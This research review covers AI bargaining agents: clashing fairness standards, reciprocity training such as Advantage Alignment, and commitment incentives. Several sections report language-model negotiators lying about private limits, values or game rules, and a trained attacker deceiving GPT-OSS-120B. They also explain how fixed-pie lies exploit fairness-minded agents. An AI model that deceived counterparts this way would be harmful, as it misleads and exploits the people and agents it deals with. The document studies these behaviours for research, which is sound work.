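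So experience with one standard can teach people to keep to it, and a shared standard may help them agree. Roth and Schoumaker did not pair students from different groups. Such pairs would have been the closest human equivalent to two agents trained on different rewards.

### Agents that bring different standards

Suppose one developer trains an agent for player 1 on the sum of the payoffs, and another trains an agent for player 2 on equality. The first agent proposes 12–4 and the second proposes 7–7. They can still reach a deal. By the sum standard, 12–4 is worth 16 and 7–7 is worth 14, so the first agent should hold out for its proposal only if its chance of success is above 87.5%. The second agent judges each deal by the smaller payoff, which is 4 in the first proposal and 7 in its own, so it should hold out only if its chance is above 57%. But an agent that has practised only with partners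 that share its standard has had no chance to learn when to give way.

Julian Stastny and colleagues tested such encounters with small networks in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In their simplest game, two players repeatedly choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if their choices differ. Meeting at Bach gives the largest total payoff, while meeting at Stravinsky gives equal payoffs. If the players toss a shared coin each round to pick the concert, they average 3 and 1.5, which gives the highest product of payoffs.

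In a second game, a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. They must step on some coins together to collect them, but each can collect other coins of its own colour alone. Always taking the shared coins gives the highest total but benefits one agent more. Under a standard that also considers inequality, the other agent may take some of its own coins to catch up. For comparison, the researchers also used two games with a single obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

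Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first, a form of tit-for-tat, trains a cooperative policy to maximise a chosen welfare function, which scores an outcome for both players together, and a punishment policy to minimise the other player's payoff. During play, the agent compares the partner's move with the cooperative one and punishes moves that look like cheating. The study used two welfare functions, the sum of the payoffs and that sum minus a penalty for the gap between the players' running totals.

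The second method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), uses no explicit welfare function. Each agent maximises its own payoff but accounts for how its updates will affect the partner's next learning step.

In the comparison games, separately trained agents generally cooperated. In the two bargaining games, agents did slightly worse with separately trained partners that had the same welfare function, and usually much worse with those that had a different one. With LOLA, separate training runs on the concert game settled on different concerts, so agents could fail to coordinate even without being given conflicting standards.

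The table shows the tit-for-tat agents' results in the coin game. Each result is scored by whichever of the two standards rates it higher, on a scale from 0 for complete failure to 1 for the best possible outcome.

| Player 1's standard | Player 2: sum | Player 2: inequity-averse | Player 2: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

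The same two standards produced 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, probably because player 1 gains more from the shared coins. In the first arrangement, player 2 takes some of its own coins to catch up, and player 1, whose standard is the sum, punishes this as cheating. When the standards are swapped, player 2 follows the sum and never takes the extra coins that player 1 would have allowed, so there is nothing to punish. Stastny and colleagues confirm that agents punished moves aimed at a different impartial standard, but they don't discuss the swap.

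If this explanation is right, the disagreement did harm only when each agent held the standard that favoured itself, which may also be the usual case in practice. In *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, Kim, Moser and Kagel (1996) had people bargain over chips worth different amounts of money to each side, and found that offers generally reflected a self-serving definition of fairness. Developers choosing a standard for their own agents would also be tempted to pick one that favours them. In the concert game, generosity doesn't help, because two players who each choose the other's favourite concert also get nothing.

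### Agents that can switch standards

Stastny and colleagues propose "norm-adaptive" policies, which can follow different standards in different circumstances. Their version gives the tit-for-tat agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. If the partner seems to be following another welfare function, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes only behaviour that it classifies as real cheating. When player 2 could use either standard, the score against a sum-only player 1 rose from 0.12 to 0.69. When player 1 could use either standard, the score against an inequity-averse player 2 was 0.91.

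The drawback is that flexible agents can be exploited. When one meets an agent with only one fairness standard, it ends up following that standard, so a developer can gain by listing only the standard it prefers. If both developers do this, their agents are back at 0.12.

Holding out helps an agent only if the other side gives way. In the concert game, suppose player 1 insists on Bach and player 2 on Stravinsky, and each follows a policy that would be an equilibrium with a partner that shares its standard. Player 1 can get at most 2, the payoff from accepting Stravinsky, because if it could get more by holding out, Stravinsky would not have been an equilibrium. Player 2 can get at most 1 for the same reason. If each also punishes every departure from its standard, both can end up with much less. To exceed these limits against an agent with a rival standard, a policy must give up some protection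 against exploitation.

Fair-minded agents can disagree only if the deals' payoffs are asymmetric. If the game is symmetric, with payoffs of 3–2 for one concert and 2–3 for the other, agents following any impartial standard would toss a coin.

### Later tests with language models

No experiment seems to have repeated this test directly with language models, by training them on different standards of fairness and then pairing them. Such an experiment could use *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a variant of the board game Diplomacy for testing cooperation. The paper constructs a small version of the game with two efficient equilibria that differ in who gets a shared province.

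The nearest experiment is in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026). Two language models debated for three rounds how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight patients. One could consult texts on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, egalitarianism or the philosopher John Rawls's principle of helping the worst-off. The other either had no framework or was given instructions or documents that favoured certain demographic groups over medical need.

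The model with a framework partly moderated its partner's bias, but the partner did not adopt the framework. The final allocation sometimes met fairness criteria that neither model would have met alone. But models with a framework did not consistently produce the allocation their framework recommends. This matters for reward design because a developer who tells a model to be egalitarian may not get an egalitarian allocation. The experiment provides little evidence about whether negotiations break down when agents hold rival standards, because only one model had a standard of fairness and neither had a payoff of its own.

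In two studies of simulated traffic, models with either a fair or an aggressive objective bargained over road space. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), 750 of 1,080 negotiations ended in agreement, and fair objectives generally led to more agreements than two aggressive ones. Agreement was less common when traffic was equally dense on both sides, although an even split should have been the obvious compromise. Perhaps unequal traffic gave one side a reason to yield.

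In *Sharing the Road* (2026), as in the coin game, the effect of a fair objective depended on the role of the agent that had it. When only one side was fair, the agreement rate differed by 29 percentage points depending on which side it was. The difference fell to 16 points when the models had no specialist knowledge of traffic.

### Values that only the other side knows

The tit-for-tat agents knew each other's payoffs both in training and in use. In a real negotiation, an agent trained on a fairness reward usually has to infer the other side's payoffs from its offers and statements.

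In the three-deal example, the most profitable lie depends on the agent's standard. If the agent maximizes the sum, player 2 can claim that every deal is worth three times as much to it, which moves the choice from 12–4 to 7–7 and raises its payoff from 4 to 7. If the agent picks the most equal deal, player 1 can report a third of its true payoffs. The deals then look like 4–4, 3–6 and 2.3–7, so the agent picks the first, and player 1 gets 12 instead of 7. Neither lie works if the agent maximizes the product, but player 1 can falsely claim to have an offer worth 6 points elsewhere, which raises its payoff from 9 to 12.

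An own-share agent is less vulnerable to false claims of need. The other side can mislead it about which offers they would accept, but not merely by claiming to need something more. Training may also make a partner-regarding agent too trusting. If it practises only with a copy that shares its joint-surplus reward, it will rarely meet the false claims it should learn to doubt.

Researchers have long known that an automated negotiator can gain by lying about its goals. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* shows this for agents that negotiate over how to arrange blocks. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) studies lies aimed at a partner who wants a fair deal. In its example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. Each fruit is worth $5 to him. Each apple is worth $10 to her, and the oranges are worth nothing to her. If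 both are honest, the equal deal gives her two apples and him the rest, for $20 each. If she claims to like all the fruit equally, he will think it fair for her to take the three apples and leave him the oranges, which gives her $30 and him $15.

This lie targets the equality standard. If she had been honest, she would have received all three apples under either the sum or the product, because 30 + 15 is more than 20 + 20, and 30 × 15 is more than 20 × 20.

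Gratch and colleagues call the tactic a "fixed-pie lie", in which the liar claims to have the same priorities as the partner so that there seem to be no good trades. They compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 combinations of two players' rankings of five issues. When the liar knew the partner's ranking, lying never lowered the liar's score. When the liar had to ask questions and give information in return, an early lie could limit later claims, and honesty sometimes did better.

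They also tested the lie on 75 people, who read a dialogue about dividing fruit and judged the final offer. The offer was the same in every version.

| What the other side said about its preferences | People who accepted | Fairness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed the same preferences | 88% | 3.73 |
| Told the truth | 58% | 2.81 |
| Said nothing | 56% | 3.04 |

People who heard the truth saw that the other side was keeping most of the gain, and many refused. The liar seemed no less trustworthy than the honest negotiator. The participants only imagined being in the negotiation, so the acceptance rates might differ with real money. The lie would also mislead an agent with Chawla and colleagues' fair reward. In the fruit example, an agent in the man's place would get a reward of 15 for his $15 if it believed the lie, but only 3.75 if it knew that the woman was getting $30.

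### Do language models lie about their values, and does it pay?

Language models do mislead each other in negotiations. *PieArena* reports lie rates from about 11% for Grok-4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, counting false statements about a model's own private limits as lies. Models may also be easy to deceive with a fixed-pie lie, in which a partner falsely claims to have the same priorities as they do. *Mind or Message?* (2026) found that when the evidence about a partner's priorities is unclear, models fall back on their own preferences, so they would already have assumed what the partner claims.

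Dishonesty does not always get an agent a better deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models negotiate grocery prices. In some games, one side knew both sides' limits and the other knew only its own. Another model rated the informed side's honesty at 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Yet the uninformed side took 58% to 70% of the surplus. The researchers think the uninformed side's ambitious offers moved the price in its favour, and the informed side's claims weren't credible enough to move it back.

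They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its own share as the reward. As a buyer, it moved the price in its favour by 45% of the surplus, and its honesty rating fell by 0.35. As a seller, its rating fell by up to 0.72, and in one version the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the damage in their jointly trained agents to more extreme offers, with little change in the wording, so it isn't clear how much the lies contributed. The Qwen3 model's opponent was also an ordinary untrained model. To measure the weakness of fairness rewards, an experiment could pair a liar with an agent trained on fairness and compare that agent's losses with those of an own-share agent facing the same liar.

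### Checking the other side's claims

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation in which one model makes a false claim about its cost, and it recommends that agents check such claims. Gratch and colleagues suggest doing this by proposing a different deal that would be equally good for the other side if its claim were true. In the fruit example, the man could offer to take the apples and leave the oranges. A woman who liked all fruit equally would not mind, but this woman would get nothing she wanted.

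The test can expose lies about which items matter more, but not lies about overall scale. A player that reports a third of its true value for every item still ranks every deal correctly, so its choices don't reveal the lie. This lie can change which deal equality or the sum selects, but not which deal the product selects. That is a practical reason to prefer the product when the other side's values are private.

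A developer can also train its own agent to be more honest. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measure how far a listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation, and use this measure in the training reward. The trained model was 77.6% less deceptive than other instruction-tuned models. In a negotiation, this training helps protect the other side from deception, but it doesn't protect the agent from a deceptive counterpart.

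## Exploitation of cooperative agents and training for reciprocity

An agent with a fixed positive partner weight gives the other side's points the same value even when that side exploits it. This let selfish agents take most of the surplus from Sunder and colleagues' prosocial agents, and greedy agents do well against Chawla and colleagues' fair ones. A reciprocal agent cooperates with cooperators and stops when the other side takes advantage. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the other player's previous move.

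Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and colleagues trained language models to divide goods in this way in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, first posted in November 2025. They compared agents trained on their own share, agents trained on the sum of both sides' payoffs, and agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method meant to produce reciprocity.

### Two games that always end in a division

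Both bargaining games last ten rounds. In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round, without talking. Each kind of object is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to each player, and both players see all the values. One kind is always worth ten times as much to the first player as to the second, another is worth ten times as much to the second as to the first, and the third is worth the same to both.

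In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. They have to talk to find out who values the coins more. Each sends one message, and then both claim a number of coins at the same time. The hands and claims are revealed before the next round, so each player can see whether the other lied.

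Both games turn claims into a division by the same rule. For ten coins,

coins received = 10 × own claim / max(10, own claim + other's claim)

If the claims add up to 10 or less, each player gets what it claimed. Otherwise the rule shrinks both claims in proportion, so claims of 10 and 5 become 6.7 and 3.3. Every round therefore ends in a division and gives the learning algorithm a useful signal.

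Under this rule, claiming more never reduces a player's share, so an agent maximising its own share in a single round would claim everything. If both players do this in Trust-and-Split, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. Each player wins about half the time, so the average is 27.5 points per round. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the winner gets 100 points and the loser 0, for an average of 50. Both players gain from this over many rounds, although the player with the losing hand gives up 5 points each round.

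### Payoffs in every pairing

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, with eight random seeds per method. They then ran 256 games per seed for each pairing. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | Own share | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
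| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Summed reward | Own share | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Reciprocal | Reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Reciprocal | Own share | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Reciprocal | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |

The own-share agents learned to tell each other the truth about their hands and then claim all the coins. Models from the Llama and Gemma families also became greedy under this reward. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any one round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, all the models were partly cooperative at first but stopped cooperating with training.

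The summed-reward agents scored almost the maximum of 50 with each other but only 17.5 against own-share agents. An agent that claimed all the coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one would have averaged 25 against a greedy opponent, so the summed-reward agents must have given away some coins even when they valued them more than their opponent did.

The reciprocal agents lost little to own-share agents, and most of that loss probably came from the opening round. An agent that was generous in the first round and greedy in the other nine would average 27.3 points against a greedy opponent's 30.0, close to the actual averages of 26.2 and 30.0.

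Piche and colleagues describe the reciprocal agents as partly exploiting the summed-reward agents, because the reciprocal agents earned 44.9 points and the summed-reward agents 37.1. But these averages include two of the eight training runs that failed and produced greedy agents. If the agents from those two runs earned what own-share agents earn in each pairing, those from the other six would have averaged about 46 points with copies of themselves. With summed-reward agents, they would have averaged about 43 and their partners about 44. The apparent exploitation could then come entirely from the failed runs.

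Split No-Comm produced a similar pattern. Reciprocal agents averaged 109.8 points with each other, out of a possible 127.5, while two players who always claim everything get 82.5 each. Against a player who always claims everything, the reciprocal agents got 82.0 points and their opponent got 86.5. A program that always cooperated got 68.3 against the same opponent, which got 141.7.

Training seems to have been necessary for this. When Piche and colleagues instructed an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the two bargaining games.

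### How Advantage Alignment assigns credit

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) developed advantage alignment for small networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. The agent's payoff is still its own points, but the method changes how much credit the learning algorithm gives each action.

Ordinary training gives an action credit equal to its advantage, which is how much better the agent did from that round onwards than in comparable games. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

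credit in round t = A(t) + β × γ × B(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) × A(k), summed over all rounds k before t

Here A(t) is the agent's own advantage in round t and B(t) is the other side's. The sum measures how well the agent has done so far, and the discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1, makes older rounds count for less. The weight β sets the strength of the whole added term. When β is zero, only ordinary own-share training remains.

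The added term favours actions that are good for the other side if the agent has done well so far, because the sum is then positive, and disfavours them if the agent has done badly and the sum is negative. The term therefore weights the other side's gain in the update, much as a partner weight does, except that the sign of the weight depends on past play.

Duque and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that the opponent learns to maximise its own payoff and chooses a move more often the more it expects to gain from it. When the opponent makes a move that helps the agent, the agent can encourage more such moves by making sure that the opponent does well afterwards. The formula therefore gives credit to later actions that help the opponent. After a harmful move, it gives credit to later actions that leave the opponent worse off.

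In a two-round version of Trust-and-Split, player A has the winning hand in round 1 and player B has it in round 2. The player with the winning hand always claims all ten coins. The other player can claim none (generous) or all ten (greedy). B therefore makes its choice in round 1, and A responds in round 2.

The settings for Trust-and-Split were β = 2 and γ = 0.96, with payoffs divided by 100. Suppose training compares four games, one for each combination of choices. In round 2, greed earns A 5 points and generosity earns it nothing, so A's advantage is +0.025 for greed and −0.025 for generosity. B gets 100 points if A is generous and 50 if A is greedy, so B's advantage is +0.25 when A is generous and −0.25 when A is greedy. A's advantage in round 1 depends mostly on B's choice.

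| B in round 1 | A in round 2 | A's advantage in round 1 | A's advantage in round 2 | Added term | A's credit in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Generous | +0.226 | −0.025 | +0.104 | +0.079 |
| Generous | Greedy | +0.274 | +0.025 | −0.126 | −0.101 |
| Greedy | Generous | −0.274 | −0.025 | −0.126 | −0.151 |
| Greedy | Greedy | −0.226 | +0.025 | +0.104 | +0.129 |

In the top row, for example, the added term is 2 × 0.96 × 0.25 × (0.96 × 0.226), or 0.104. Ordinary training would use only A's advantage in round 2, so it would reinforce greed whatever B had done. With the added term, training reinforces generosity by A if B was generous and greed if B was greedy.

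No rounds come before round 1, so the added term is zero for B's choice in that round and B learns only from its own payoff. Once A has learned to reciprocate, that payoff is enough for B to learn to be generous, because B gives up 5 points in round 1 and gains 50 in round 2.

Agents become greedy if the weight β is too small. If it is too large, the added term overwhelms the agent's own payoff. Piche and colleagues found that agents can then increase the term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. For each game, the researchers chose the smallest β that reliably prevented greedy play.

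Duque and colleagues also proved that the method leaves any Nash equilibrium in place, meaning any pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Two players who are always greedy are in such an equilibrium, so the added term does not make them change. Varied opponents are therefore important during training. Piche and colleagues had each agent play half its games against earlier versions of itself. Without these games, the average in Split No-Comm fell from 111 points to 83, the greedy level. But variety alone was not enough, because every run with β = 0 became greedy even with the earlier versions included.

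The earlier experiments with small networks gave similar results. In a negotiation game with the same division rule, Duque and colleagues found that agents trained on summed rewards did well with each other but badly against agents trained on their own share. In a harvesting game, five copies of each trained agent shared apple bushes with two exploiters. The best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0, and no other method scored above 0.94. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for larger groups, which adds a separate term for each other agent.

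### Attacks on a fixed agent

To test whether an agent could be exploited, Piche and colleagues froze it and trained an attacker against it, rewarding the attacker for its own points. One target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, set to low reasoning effort. It was much larger than the attacker, but the attacker began to exploit it after about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, and the gap between their payoffs kept widening.

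Some of the attacker's gains came from lying about the rules. In one kind of exchange, it held scissors against GPT-OSS-120B's rock, claimed scissors beat rock, and said it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and claimed less. In the published example, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not consider whether the attacker was deceiving it. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model also set to low effort, ended the same way.

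When the target was the reciprocal agent, the attacker learned to cooperate because cooperation gave it a higher payoff. In the table of payoffs, an own-share agent gets 30.0 against a reciprocal agent, while another reciprocal agent gets 41.6.

As with any trained exploiter, this gives only a lower bound on exploitability. At least one small weakness must remain, because no agent can punish greed in the last round. An attacker that cooperated for nine rounds and then claimed everything would gain 5 points if it had the losing hand in the tenth round. Averaged over ten rounds and both kinds of hand, the gain is a quarter of a point per round, which would be hard to see in a training curve.

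These games were also unusual in that a player punishes greed by claiming more coins, which raises its own payoff in that round. In Deal or No Deal, a player punishes greed by refusing a deal and loses points too, so a reciprocal agent might have a much higher breakdown rate.

### Failed runs and the other side's payoffs

In each bargaining game, the agent turned greedy in two of the eight runs, and in the prisoner's dilemma one run was unstable. The failures may have been partly technical, because in the failing runs the probabilities the model used when writing drifted from those the training algorithm calculated, and the model stopped following the required format. A developer could test for such runs and discard them, but would have to train several agents to get a good one.

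The method also failed with a second model family. Piche and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split three times, with the settings they had used for Qwen. All three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text. The researchers did not tune the settings for Olmo3, so other settings might have worked.

A more basic limit is that the formula includes the other side's advantage, so the trainer must know both sides' payoffs, as with a partner weight. The finished agent doesn't need that information, but it must recognise when the other side has been greedy. Trust-and-Split makes this easy by revealing the hands after every round. A real buyer rarely learns the seller's limit, and without it cannot tell whether the seller refused to lower the price out of greed or necessity.

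Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, train an agent without access to the other player's payoffs. The agent predicts how the other player will respond to each action, then estimates that player's gain as the payoff it would expect for itself if they swapped places. It learns a cooperative policy, which adds this estimate to its own expected payoff, and a hostile policy, which subtracts it. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much the other player's moves have reduced its payoff. When the total passes a threshold, it uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then returns to the cooperative one.

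In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent with only a cooperative policy earned 0.7 points per round against an own-share learner, which earned 3.7. An agent with both cooperative and defecting policies got the same kind of learner to cooperate, and together they earned 5.99 points per round out of a possible 6. Two own-share learners playing each other earned a combined 2.

Morri and colleagues tested this only on small two-player games in which both sides face similar choices. It worked when the payoffs differed in size but kept the same order. In bargaining, the best trades are possible because the two sides value things differently. An agent that judged the other side's gain by its own values would miss those trades, as would an agent deceived into thinking that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

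### Random partner weights during training

Reciprocity can also emerge from ordinary reinforcement learning if agents are unsure about each other's motives. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained small recurrent networks with partner weights that changed from game to game. In some games, an agent's reward was its own payoff; in others, it was a random mixture of its own and other agents' payoffs. Each agent received a noisy report of everyone's weights, along with the noise level of its own report. For the test, Baker set all partner weights to zero and told the agents so.

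The noise gives agents a reason to watch what others do. An agent that can't tell from its report whether its partner shares its interests can infer this from the partner's moves. A partner that cooperates probably shares the agent's interests, and one that defects probably doesn't, so cooperating with a partner that cooperates is likely to benefit the agent. The agents learned to reciprocate in this way and continued to do so in the test, where each could gain only its own payoff.

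In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents rewarded for their own share learned to always defect. Baker's agents mostly cooperated with copies of themselves, and they defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained with more uncertainty began cooperating sooner. Reciprocity never appeared when teammates shared rewards equally and everyone knew the teams.

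Unlike Advantage Alignment, this method works with an unmodified learning algorithm. It makes no assumption about how the opponent learns, but the trainer must know all the agents' payoffs in order to mix them. The method also needs a lot of training. In a survival game where three agents competed for food, 1,000 training iterations took about 3.8 million games, and the agents still formed teams less well than agents with fixed teammates. Baker did not test bargaining or language models, so the two methods' results can't be compared directly.

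A more recent experiment suggests that uncertainty about the opponent may be enough to produce cooperation without any change to the reward. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models on their own payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a simple strategy drawn at random, without being told which it was facing. The learners came to cooperate with each other. When the researchers identified the opponent at the start, or removed the simple strategies, the learners always defected.

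Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion. An agent that adapts to its opponent during a game is vulnerable to one that rewards it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. But the vulnerability is a danger when only one side can exploit it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model to influence how another one learned. The first model steered its opponent into exploitable behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, and improved both sides' results in a stag hunt.

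### Deals that happen only once

In a single-round game, the term that Advantage Alignment adds is always zero, because it sums over earlier rounds and there are none. The method then becomes ordinary own-share training, which in the two division games means claiming everything.

An agent that learned reciprocity in repeated games would also make a generous first move in a one-off game, where it has no later round in which to retaliate. It would therefore be as exploitable there as an agent that always cooperates. In a single round of Trust-and-Split, a generous player averages 25 points against a greedy opponent's 52.5. Over ten rounds, retaliation reduces the opponent's average to about 30.

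Training both sides on their own share doesn't solve the problem either. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a buyer and a seller together in price negotiations, with no memory carried over from one deal to the next. The resulting prices favoured the seller, and the total gain fell below that of the untrained models.

Still, a cooperative agent is at less risk in a one-off negotiation with binding agreements than in a single round of Split No-Comm. In Split No-Comm, a player who leaves the books to the other side cannot make this conditional on getting the hats. In Deal or No Deal, the player can offer that exchange, and neither transfer happens unless both sides agree, so the swap does not depend on trust. An agent can still lose through a lopsided division or a lie about values, and it then relies on its acceptance threshold for protection.

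A single negotiation usually contains several offers, so an agent could reciprocate within it by answering a concession with a concession. Language models don't seem to do this well by default. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), two models negotiated a car sale with ten terms to settle. Telling the seller the buyer's priorities did not help the seller get a better deal, because the seller often simply conceded on them.

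Applying Advantage Alignment to individual offers would not be straightforward. In Deal or No Deal the payoff arrives only at the end, so simply comparing whole games gives every turn in a game the same advantage. Suppose four negotiations over the sample pool end at 7–6, 7–6, 9–2 and 0–0. With payoffs divided by 10, the advantages in the failed negotiation are −0.575 for A and −0.35 for B. Their product is positive, so the term that Advantage Alignment adds favours the moves that led to the breakdown. With β = 1 and no discounting, A's total credit in the failed game rises from −0.575 on the first turn to +0.03 on the fourth.

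A network that estimated the value of each position could separate good turns from bad ones. But Piche and colleagues avoided such estimates because they are often unstable in language model training.

Information from outside the deal can partly replace a shared history. Baker tested this with three agents who took turns playing the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. One agent only watched until the last round, when it played one of the others for the first time. It defected much more often if it had seen that player defect against someone else. Agents trained without uncertainty never learned to do this. In a market, reviews or gossip could supply the same information. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies gossip among self-interested language models and notes that older models of reputation often assume a central monitor, which many real markets lack.

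Reputation has worked poorly for language models so far. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In one-off games, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. The researchers then changed the rules in several ways and measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved.

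| Rule | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One-off game | 7% |
| New partner each round, with the partner's recent history and that of its past partners | 23% |
| New partner each round, with only the partner's own recent history | 32% |
| Same partner each round | 59% |
| Players may let a neutral mediator choose for them | 70% |
| Players may agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

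The mediator and the payments work even if the players never meet again. An agreed payment can also discourage lying when the truth eventually comes out. Under a warranty, for example, a seller who overstates a product's quality has to compensate the buyer later. A warranty would not help if the seller lied about the lowest price they would accept, because the buyer cannot check that even after the sale.

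## Which reward a self-interested developer would choose

A neutral mediator or a system of binding payments works only if both sides, or the marketplace they meet in, adopt it. A single developer controls only its own agent's reward. Even if the developer cares only about that agent's payoff, a reward other than own share can earn the agent more, because an opponent that knows the reward will bargain differently in response.

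### Binding oneself

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, later a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*) imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is not convincing, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

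The buyer's new incentive is his own payoff, minus $5,000 if he agrees to a price above $16,000. A developer could use the same formula as a training reward. If the training works, the agent never incurs the penalty because it never agrees to a price above $16,000.

Hiring a negotiator can have the same effect. Schelling noted that the owner can give the negotiator instructions that nobody can change in time, or choose a negotiator with different incentives. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than the driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. A trained agent can offer both advantages, since its policy can stay fixed during a negotiation and its reward can differ from its owner's payoff.

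However, the commitment works only if the other side can see it and cannot undo it. In the house example, the seller could find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. With a software agent, a seller who can reach the owner can ask the owner for the price that the agent refused.

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies how company owners choose to pay their managers. Owners reward managers for extra output by more than it adds to profit when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and by less when firms compete on price.

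A small example shows why. Two firms produce at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 4 units and earns 16. Suppose one owner gives its manager a partner weight of −1/3, and the rival's manager knows this. The first firm expands to 4.8 units, the rival cuts back to 3.6, and the first firm's profit rises to 17.28 while the rival's falls to 12.96. The rival's owner can do better by choosing the same weight. Each firm then produces 4.5 units and earns 13.5, less than the 16 it earned when both managers maximised profit.

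### When generosity pays

A self-interested developer can also profit from making its agent care about the other player's payoff. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (discussion paper 1994, journal article 1998), Bester and Güth model how preferences evolve when players act on them but those who earn more become more common. They find that whether altruism or selfishness prevails depends on how one player's action affects the other's best response.

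DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, describe a game that covers both cases. Each player chooses an effort and receives

payoff = own effort × (m + κ × other's effort − own effort)

The example of the two firms is this game with m = 12 and κ = −1. When κ is positive, each player's effort makes the other's more productive. The stable partner weight is κ/(2 − κ), a result that DiGiovanni and colleagues credit to Alex Possajennikov. At κ = 0.5, this weight is 1/3. Two own-share players would earn 64 each. If one of them adopts the weight of 1/3, it works harder, and the other responds by working harder too. The player that adopted the weight then earns 64.3, and the other earns 66.9. If both adopt it, each earns 67.5.

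Dividing a fixed pie is more like the example of the firms, because a player whose opponent won't lower a demand does best to ask for less. Searching for good swaps may be closer to the game with a positive κ, because disclosing one's values is more useful when the other side also discloses theirs. A developer could then want an agent that is tough about price and open about its priorities, and no single partner weight describes that combination.

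Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, generalised the argument by proving that in almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoff, some amount of distortion benefits the player. The payoff curve is flat at the player's best action, so a slight departure from that action barely lowers the payoff. The opponent's reaction usually has a larger effect, and the player can choose the direction of the distortion to make that reaction favourable. The same reasoning applies to someone who hires a delegate with different preferences.

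The proof requires actions that vary continuously, such as output or effort, so the theorem does not directly cover most bargaining games, where players accept or refuse offers. The main results also assume that the opponent sees the player's preferences, though Heifetz and colleagues show in one example that distortion can survive when the opponent sees them with some noise.

### Envy in the one-offer game

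In the ultimatum game, an envious responder's acceptance threshold rises towards half the pie as its envy weight α grows. A proposer that is rewarded only for its own share and can observe α offers exactly this threshold. The responder's developer should therefore make α as large as possible, even though the developer does not care about equality.

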